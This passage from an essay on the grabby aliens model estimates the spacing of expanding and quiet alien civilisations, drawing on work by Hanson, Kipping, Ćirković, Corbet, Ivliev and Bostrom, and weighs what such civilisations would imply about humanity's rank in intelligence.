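spacing = cube root of (galaxies per civilisation / galaxies per cubic megaparsec)

A conventional round figure for the density of galaxies is 0.01 per cubic megaparsec, where a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years. At that density, one civilisation per million galaxies means one per 100 million cubic megaparsecs, which is the volume of a cube about 460 megaparsecs, or 1.5 billion light-years, on each side.

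However, the number of galaxies depends on how small a group of stars can be and still count as a galaxy. Hanson and colleagues count every group with more than a million times the Sun's mass, which gives 0.07 galaxies per cubic megaparsec. Their figure of "one per million galaxies" is based on this count, so the shorter spacing in the middle column fits their results better.

| Galaxies per civilisation | Spacing at 0.07 galaxies per cubic megaparsec | Spacing at 0.01 |
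|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110 megaparsecs (370 million light-years) | 215 megaparsecs (700 million light-years) |
| 1 million | 240 megaparsecs (790 million light-years) | 460 megaparsecs (1.5 billion light-years) |
| 30 million | 750 megaparsecs (2.5 billion light-years) | 1,440 megaparsecs (4.7 billion light-years) |

The middle estimate, about 800 million light-years, is roughly 300 times the distance to the Andromeda galaxy. Nothing happening now at even the shortest distance in the table could affect Earth in the next 300 million years. The territories are smaller than "a million galaxies" suggests, because most of the galaxies counted are tiny. A million of them contain about as many stars as 1,000 Milky Ways.

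These distances assume that civilisations form a regular grid. If they were scattered at random, the nearest would be a little over half as far away on average. The model's spacing falls between these two cases, because no grabby civilisation can begin close to a much older one. The count also includes civilisations that have not begun yet, so if half have begun, those that exist today are about a quarter further apart than the table shows.

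The distances and meeting times are consistent. Two civilisations that begin at the same moment, 790 million light-years apart, and expand at half light speed will meet after about 790 million years, which is well within Hanson and colleagues' range. According to Overcoming Bias, doubling the speed in the model doubles the spacing if everything else stays the same. At a tenth of light speed, the spacing would be about 160 million light-years, so the estimate depends heavily on how we interpret the empty sky.

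### Quiet civilisations nearby

Quiet civilisations could also exist much closer to us. Grabby civilisations presumably start out quiet, so the number of quiet ones depends on what share of them later expand. If one in ten does, there are ten quiet civilisations for every grabby one.

Hanson and colleagues calculate how high the ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations must be for us to expect to find any quiet ones. With *n* at 6, the ratio must exceed 10,000 for us to expect even one other quiet civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. If quiet civilisations last a million years each, it must exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active in the galaxy now. These figures assume expansion at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, the first falls by a factor of eight and the second by a factor of four.

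If one quiet civilisation in 100 becomes grabby, for example, the expected number of other civilisations that have ever existed in our galaxy is about 0.01. *Grabby Aliens*, the model's website, points out that a higher ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations improves our chances of finding a neighbour but lowers humanity's chances of ever spreading through space. Humanity might not spread because it chooses not to, or because it goes extinct.

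### Filling the universe without hard steps

S. Jay Olson published a model of civilisations that expand across the universe in 2015, before the grabby aliens model. Like Hanson and colleagues, Olson used the fact that we see no such civilisations to estimate how fast they expand, and the date when humanity appeared to estimate how often they arise. His account of when civilisations begin was more complicated, and Hanson and colleagues replaced it with the power law from hard steps.

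*The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) drops hard steps, partly because of the objections by Mills and colleagues. The title refers to Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, who argued that self-copying machines would have filled the Milky Way by now if anybody in it had ever launched them. Kipping extends the argument to the whole universe. In the paper's model, every galaxy has the same small chance per year, after a chosen starting date, of launching a wave of such machines, or of anything else that spreads and stops new observers from arising, whether or not the wave is visible.

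If an average of X waves would have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of galaxies already filled is

*f* = 1 − e^(−X)

Leaving out the expansion of space and the small chance that a galaxy launches its own wave,

X = (π/3) × *g* × λ × *u*³ × T⁴

Here *g* is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, λ is the rate at which each galaxy launches waves, *u* is the waves' speed and T is the time since waves became possible. The speed is cubed because a wave spreads in three dimensions, so waves that travel ten times as fast can fill the same share of the universe with a thousandth as many launches.

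Kipping's main calculations include the expansion of space. In one, waves become possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, about as long as Earth took to produce humans. At a tenth of light speed, half the universe is full today if one galaxy in a million has ever launched a wave. Near light speed, one in a billion is enough, or about 120 launches in the whole observable universe. A more cautious calculation starts at 7.3 billion years, which leaves time for rocky planets to form first. At a tenth of light speed, one galaxy in 240,000 must then have launched a wave for half the universe to be full today.

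Ten times as many launches would take the universe from half full (X = 0.69) to 99.9% full (X = 6.9), leaving only one galaxy in a thousand untouched. Our galaxy is evidently untouched, so either such waves of expansion are extremely rare or they have not reached us yet.

As with Cook's results, the choice between these depends partly on how we reason from our own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, living in an untouched place tells us little about how full the universe is, since observers like us can exist only in such places. Under the self-indication assumption, Kipping finds that the most favoured universe is about 63% full. If launches were much rarer, civilisations like ours would presumably be rarer too, and if launches were much more common, there would be hardly any room for us. Kipping presents this as a rough argument because it leaves out how long stars and civilisations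 last.

Kipping's figure of one galaxy in a million can't be compared directly with the similar figure from Hanson and colleagues, because the two assume different expansion speeds. At half the speed of light, one launch per 125 million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe under Kipping's formula. With 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec, the launch sites would be about 7.6 billion light-years apart, nearly ten times the middle estimate from the grabby aliens model. The difference comes mainly from when civilisations begin. Filling the same space takes far fewer civilisations with a constant launch rate, because many waves have had billions of years to spread, than with hard steps, which make most civilisations begin late and leave them less time to expand.

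If Mills and colleagues are right about hard steps, the nearest expanding civilisation could therefore be several billion light-years away even if such civilisations already filled half the universe. Kipping's model does not require them to have filled half of it, and would fit our empty sky equally well if no civilisation had ever begun to expand.

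## What distant civilisations would imply about humanity's rank

An expanding civilisation 800 million light-years away could not affect anyone on Earth for a very long time, but its existence might still show that humans rank far below the greatest existing intelligence. The argument is that expanding civilisations exist, that they are much older than ours, and that so much time and territory must have brought their intelligence close to the physical maximum. The grabby aliens model supports the claim about age, provided that such civilisations exist, but it does not include intelligence.

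### Whether age brings intelligence

With six hard steps, the number of civilisations expected to have begun by a given date rises with the sixth power of time, if none prevents another from arising. Half of those expected by now would have begun more than 1.5 billion years ago, and only about one in 230 within the last ten million years. The civilisations that actually exist would tend to be even older, because early ones prevent many later ones from arising.

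In *Permanence*, Ćirković infers a similar gap from the ages of planets. Earth-like planets in the Milky Way are on average about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so a typical civilisation on one of them might be as far ahead of us as we are of the microbes of a billion years ago. This assumes that life develops at roughly the same pace everywhere, which is doubtful if evolution depends on hard steps whose timing is a matter of luck.

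The essay then examines a reason to doubt that civilisations grow more intelligent with age, taken from a 2002 novel by Karl Schroeder. On this view, intelligence is a biological trait that lasts only while it helps a species survive. People can throw a ball without calculating its path, and a species that had mastered physics as thoroughly as people have mastered throwing might maintain its machines by instinct. Over millions of years, descendants that no longer needed to think would replace those that did, much as cave fish lost their eyes. Ćirković considers the idea flawed but worth investigating. One weakness is that it relies on natural selection, whereas a civilisation whose minds were software could compare each copy with the original and correct any drift.

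The historian Steven Dick expects the opposite. His "Intelligence Principle", quoted in Ćirković's *Against the Empire* (2008), is that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". This is an assumption about how cultures develop, and human societies spend most of their effort on things other than improving intelligence. Even if the principle is right, improvement could stop at the best version of one design, well short of the maximum that physics allows.

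### What it takes to spread

A swarm of fairly stupid machines could do everything that makes a civilisation grabby. Hanson and colleagues base their case for expansion on selection and regard individual motives as mostly irrelevant.

*Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) describes a self-replicating probe as a collection of machines that can together build another set from the materials in most star systems. No single machine has to copy itself, and makers who could match a human mind might still want to limit the probes' intelligence. One detailed design has a mass of about ten million tonnes, including fuel. Accelerating that mass to half the speed of light would take at least as much energy as humanity now uses in 220,000 years, but the Sun gives off the same amount in about a third of a second. Fast expansion with heavy probes therefore requires control of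 a star's energy, which depends more on resources than on intelligence.

An expanding civilisation still has to design its first probe. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that launching a project to colonise the whole reachable universe would be a relatively simple task for a civilisation that already spanned many stars. Humans are not close to that stage, yet they already have AI systems that can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If other species also build thinking machines before starships, most expanding civilisations would have had machines more capable than any individual human when they set out. This is a reasonable guess from one example, and it makes it likely that an expanding civilisation surpasses us, but not that it is anywhere near the physical maximum of intelligence.

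### Staying at home

The most intelligent civilisation might never expand. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps taking new territory, with a "city-state", which stays near its home star and tries to use its resources perfectly. Delays and noise make a scattered civilisation worse at computing, so one that cared mainly about thinking might prefer to stay compact. It would not necessarily run out of energy soon. Fusion in a star turns less than 1% of the star's mass into usable energy, and the gravitational field of the burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times as much.

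Such a civilisation would also be hard to find. Earth's night side looks inhabited from space because street lamps waste electricity by shining into the sky. A civilisation that used every photon would be almost invisible. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* likewise predicts that the most advanced civilisations will be small, compact and highly efficient.

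A few expanding civilisations could still end up with most of the territory, but they wouldn't necessarily be the most intelligent. A civilisation with one star could be more intelligent than one that used a million stars badly.

However, a civilisation could be quiet without being highly intelligent. In *Too Damned Quiet?*, Kent (2011) suggests that conspicuous species may attract predators from other planets, so the survivors are the ones nobody notices. Some would hide out of prudence, but others might lack the intelligence or interest to announce themselves.

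### How many quiet civilisations there could be

If expanding civilisations are as common as Hanson and colleagues estimate, quiet ones can be common only if they very rarely start expanding. The chance that a quiet civilisation does so must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect even one other civilisation in our galaxy's history. In a Twitter poll by one of them, the median answer for humanity's chance of expanding was about 40%. If that were typical, the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy's history would be about 1 in 4,000.

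If quiet civilisations last indefinitely, as very capable ones might, the same 1 in 10,000 is enough for us to expect one in the galaxy today. None of this limits how many quiet civilisations there could be if no civilisation ever expands.

In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) thinks there may be about 100,000 civilisations in our galaxy. This is the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between a single civilisation and ten billion, which is roughly the number of stars left after excluding the small, dim ones. Corbet admits that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. In the grabby aliens model, there could be that many civilisations only if the chance of one turning grabby were below one in a billion, even if quiet civilisations last forever.

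Corbet argues that nobody has filled the galaxy because technology stops at a common ceiling. On this account, other civilisations may be well ahead of us, but none has made another leap as large as harnessing electricity. They might send out probes for a while, then stop because every civilisation they found was much like the last and because self-copying machines could become dangerous. Corbet concedes that this may be the weakest part of the explanation, since every civilisation would have to stop before filling the galaxy.

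The evidence for a ceiling is weak. Corbet notes that computer chips are improving more slowly and that energy use per person in the United States has fallen since 1979. But a country can do more computing with less energy, just as a new laptop can do more than an old desktop computer while using less power. A limit on energy also isn't a limit on thought, because physics allows far more computation per kilogram than a brain performs. Any ceiling should apply to every species, as Corbet says, but that is no reason to expect it to be just above the level humans have reached.

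### Crowded or empty

Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, argue that a moderately populated universe is unlikely. They begin with an example from the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone who drops an unknown chemical into many beakers of water should expect it to dissolve in nearly all of them or nearly none, because it would dissolve in half of them only if the conditions were delicately balanced.

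For civilisations, Kipping and Lewis imagine a fixed number of places that can each hold one. If *r* is the rate at which civilisations arise in an empty place divided by the rate at which existing ones die out, the share of places occupied settles at

*F* = *r* / (1 + *r*)

About 0.1% of the places are full when *r* is 0.001, and about 99.9% are full when *r* is 1,000. Nobody knows *r*, even roughly. If every power of ten between 10^(−10) and 10^10 is equally likely, the chance that between 1% and 99% of the places are full is about 20%. If the range runs from 10^(−30) to 10^30, the chance is about 7%. The universe is therefore probably almost full or almost empty. Kipping and Lewis favour the empty case because Earth's surroundings look empty and Earth had no technological species for most of its history.

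They consider two ways in which the universe could be full of civilisations even though we see none. Grabby civilisations might have filled most of it but not yet reached us, or a technological ceiling might keep all civilisations too faint to notice. They call the ceiling contrived and unfounded. They also reject the principle behind Corbet's estimate, that whatever is true of us is probably typical. Earth has oceans, for example, but that doesn't show that most planets do, because humans could hardly have evolved on a dry one.

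However, an "almost empty" galaxy could still hold many civilisations. Corbet's 100,000 would occupy only one in a million of the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars. Kipping and Lewis reply that *r* has no known lower limit and could as easily be 10^(−30), in which case the chance of finding anyone in a galaxy of that size is about 10^(−19). Their argument makes a crowded galaxy unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the galaxy is thinly populated or we are alone in it.

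### Expansion that nobody would notice

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) questions whether expansion would be visible. Ivliev imagines a civilisation with AI-run industry in space that can repair and extend itself. It sends 10-kilogram probes rather than settlers, and these carry archives, instruments and perhaps genomes. Accelerating each probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply a probe for every star within about 100 light-years. If each probe built two or three more, they could spread throughout their region of the galaxy in about ten million years.

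A civilisation might do this to insure itself. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it at home, *V* is the value it places on survival and *c* is the cost of the backups, they are worthwhile when

*p* × *V* > *c*

Ivliev argues that *c* would be so small that at least some civilisations would go ahead. The formula leaves out the danger the probes themselves would pose. Ivliev proposes strict limits on copying, but those limits would have to hold in up to a billion machines for millions of years.

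Ivliev concludes that an old civilisation of this kind probably did not arise close enough to reach us, since we have found none of its probes. Our failure to find any is weak evidence, because a telescope would not detect a dead 10-kilogram probe on an asteroid. Ivliev accepts that searches for such objects are underdeveloped.

If expansion is hard to see, it could also be slow, which would put civilisations closer together. At 1% of the speed of light, the typical spacing in the grabby aliens model would shrink from about 800 million light-years to 16 million. *Are Expansive Aliens Obvious?*, a post on Hanson's blog, explains that the model would still apply if we could tell that we were not inside another civilisation's territory. But Ivliev's probes could already be in the solar system without anyone knowing, and in that case the model gives no distance.

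### Minds that matter without contact

Bostrom (2024) argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that more capable minds elsewhere could matter to us even if we never meet them. The "cosmic host" is the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligent machines, gods, or the operators of a simulation we live in. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, mainly because one could exist in so many ways, though he considers it far from certain that the observable universe contains other civilisations.

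The host could influence places it cannot reach by predicting how distant species behave and, in the regions it controls, treating things they care about better if they cooperate. A species that worked this out would have a reason to cooperate, even if no signal had passed between them. Bostrom adds a moral reason, using the analogy of a passenger who shares a sleeping compartment with several people who want the window open. The passenger should perhaps leave it open, even if he is strong enough to shut it. Given humanity's "inferior status", Bostrom recommends humility and thinks we should design any superintelligence we build to respect the host's norms.

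*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this depends on a series of assumptions. The host's members would have to be rational, coordinate across enormous distances and hold stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Some of those preferences would have to bind us, and an ASI would have to be able to discover them. Some advanced civilisations might be indifferent to everyone else, or dormant until the universe is colder. The post also distinguishes norms from domination, in which a rule holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it. Greater intelligence would not by itself give the host moral authority. Humility is also hard to practise when nobody knows what the host wants.

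A host beyond the reach of any signal would affect us only through our beliefs about it, as a dead father affects a daughter who keeps a promise to him, so it is not within reach in the sense used here. If we were in a simulation, its operators would be within reach now, because they could intervene at any moment, and they would probably be more intelligent than we are.

### Humanity's rank in three cases

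The table counts AI systems on Earth as humanity's tools and takes the next million years as the period for what is within reach.

| Case | Rank by greatest existing intelligence | Rank by greatest intelligence within reach |
|---|---|---|
| No one else exists | First | First |
| Grabby civilisations a billion light-years apart | Probably below several hundred thousand others | Almost certainly first |
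| Quiet civilisations common nearby | Probably near the bottom | Probably near the bottom |

If no other civilisation exists, humanity ranks first by default, and its rank doesn't show how far humans are from the physical maximum. If AI systems count as rivals instead of tools, humanity could lose first place even if there are no other civilisations.

The observable universe has a radius of about 46 billion light-years, so in the grabby case it has room for about 400,000 civilisations spaced a billion light-years apart. If each has surpassed us, humanity ranks roughly 400,000th, not counting quiet civilisations. The nearest one must have begun less than a billion years ago, or we would already see it. If it expands at half the speed of light, it can't arrive for at least another billion years. The chance that its first light reaches us in the next million years is about one in a thousand.

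Of the three cases, only the quiet one would probably lower humanity's rank among the civilisations within reach. Corbet's 100,000 civilisations would be roughly 400 light-years apart, so a question and its answer would take about 800 years. Radio telescopes now under construction might detect a civilisation like ours at up to 650 light-years. If each civilisation lasts a million years after its industrial revolution, only about 27 of the 100,000 would be younger than ours. Humanity would then rank near the bottom in technology and probably in intelligence, but if all civilisations face the same upper limit on intelligence, the gap in intelligence between bottom and top might be small.

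An infinite universe would change only humanity's rank among all existing civilisations. Bostrom notes that if space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many civilisations, including infinitely many extremely advanced ones. Humanity would then have no numerical rank, because infinitely many others would be ahead of it. Any level of intelligence that has some chance of arising in a region would also arise somewhere, so the greatest existing intelligence would come arbitrarily close to the most a civilisation could achieve with all the matter it could ever reach. But the nearest such civilisation might be so far away that its light will never reach Earth, which would leave humanity's rank among civilisations within reach unchanged.
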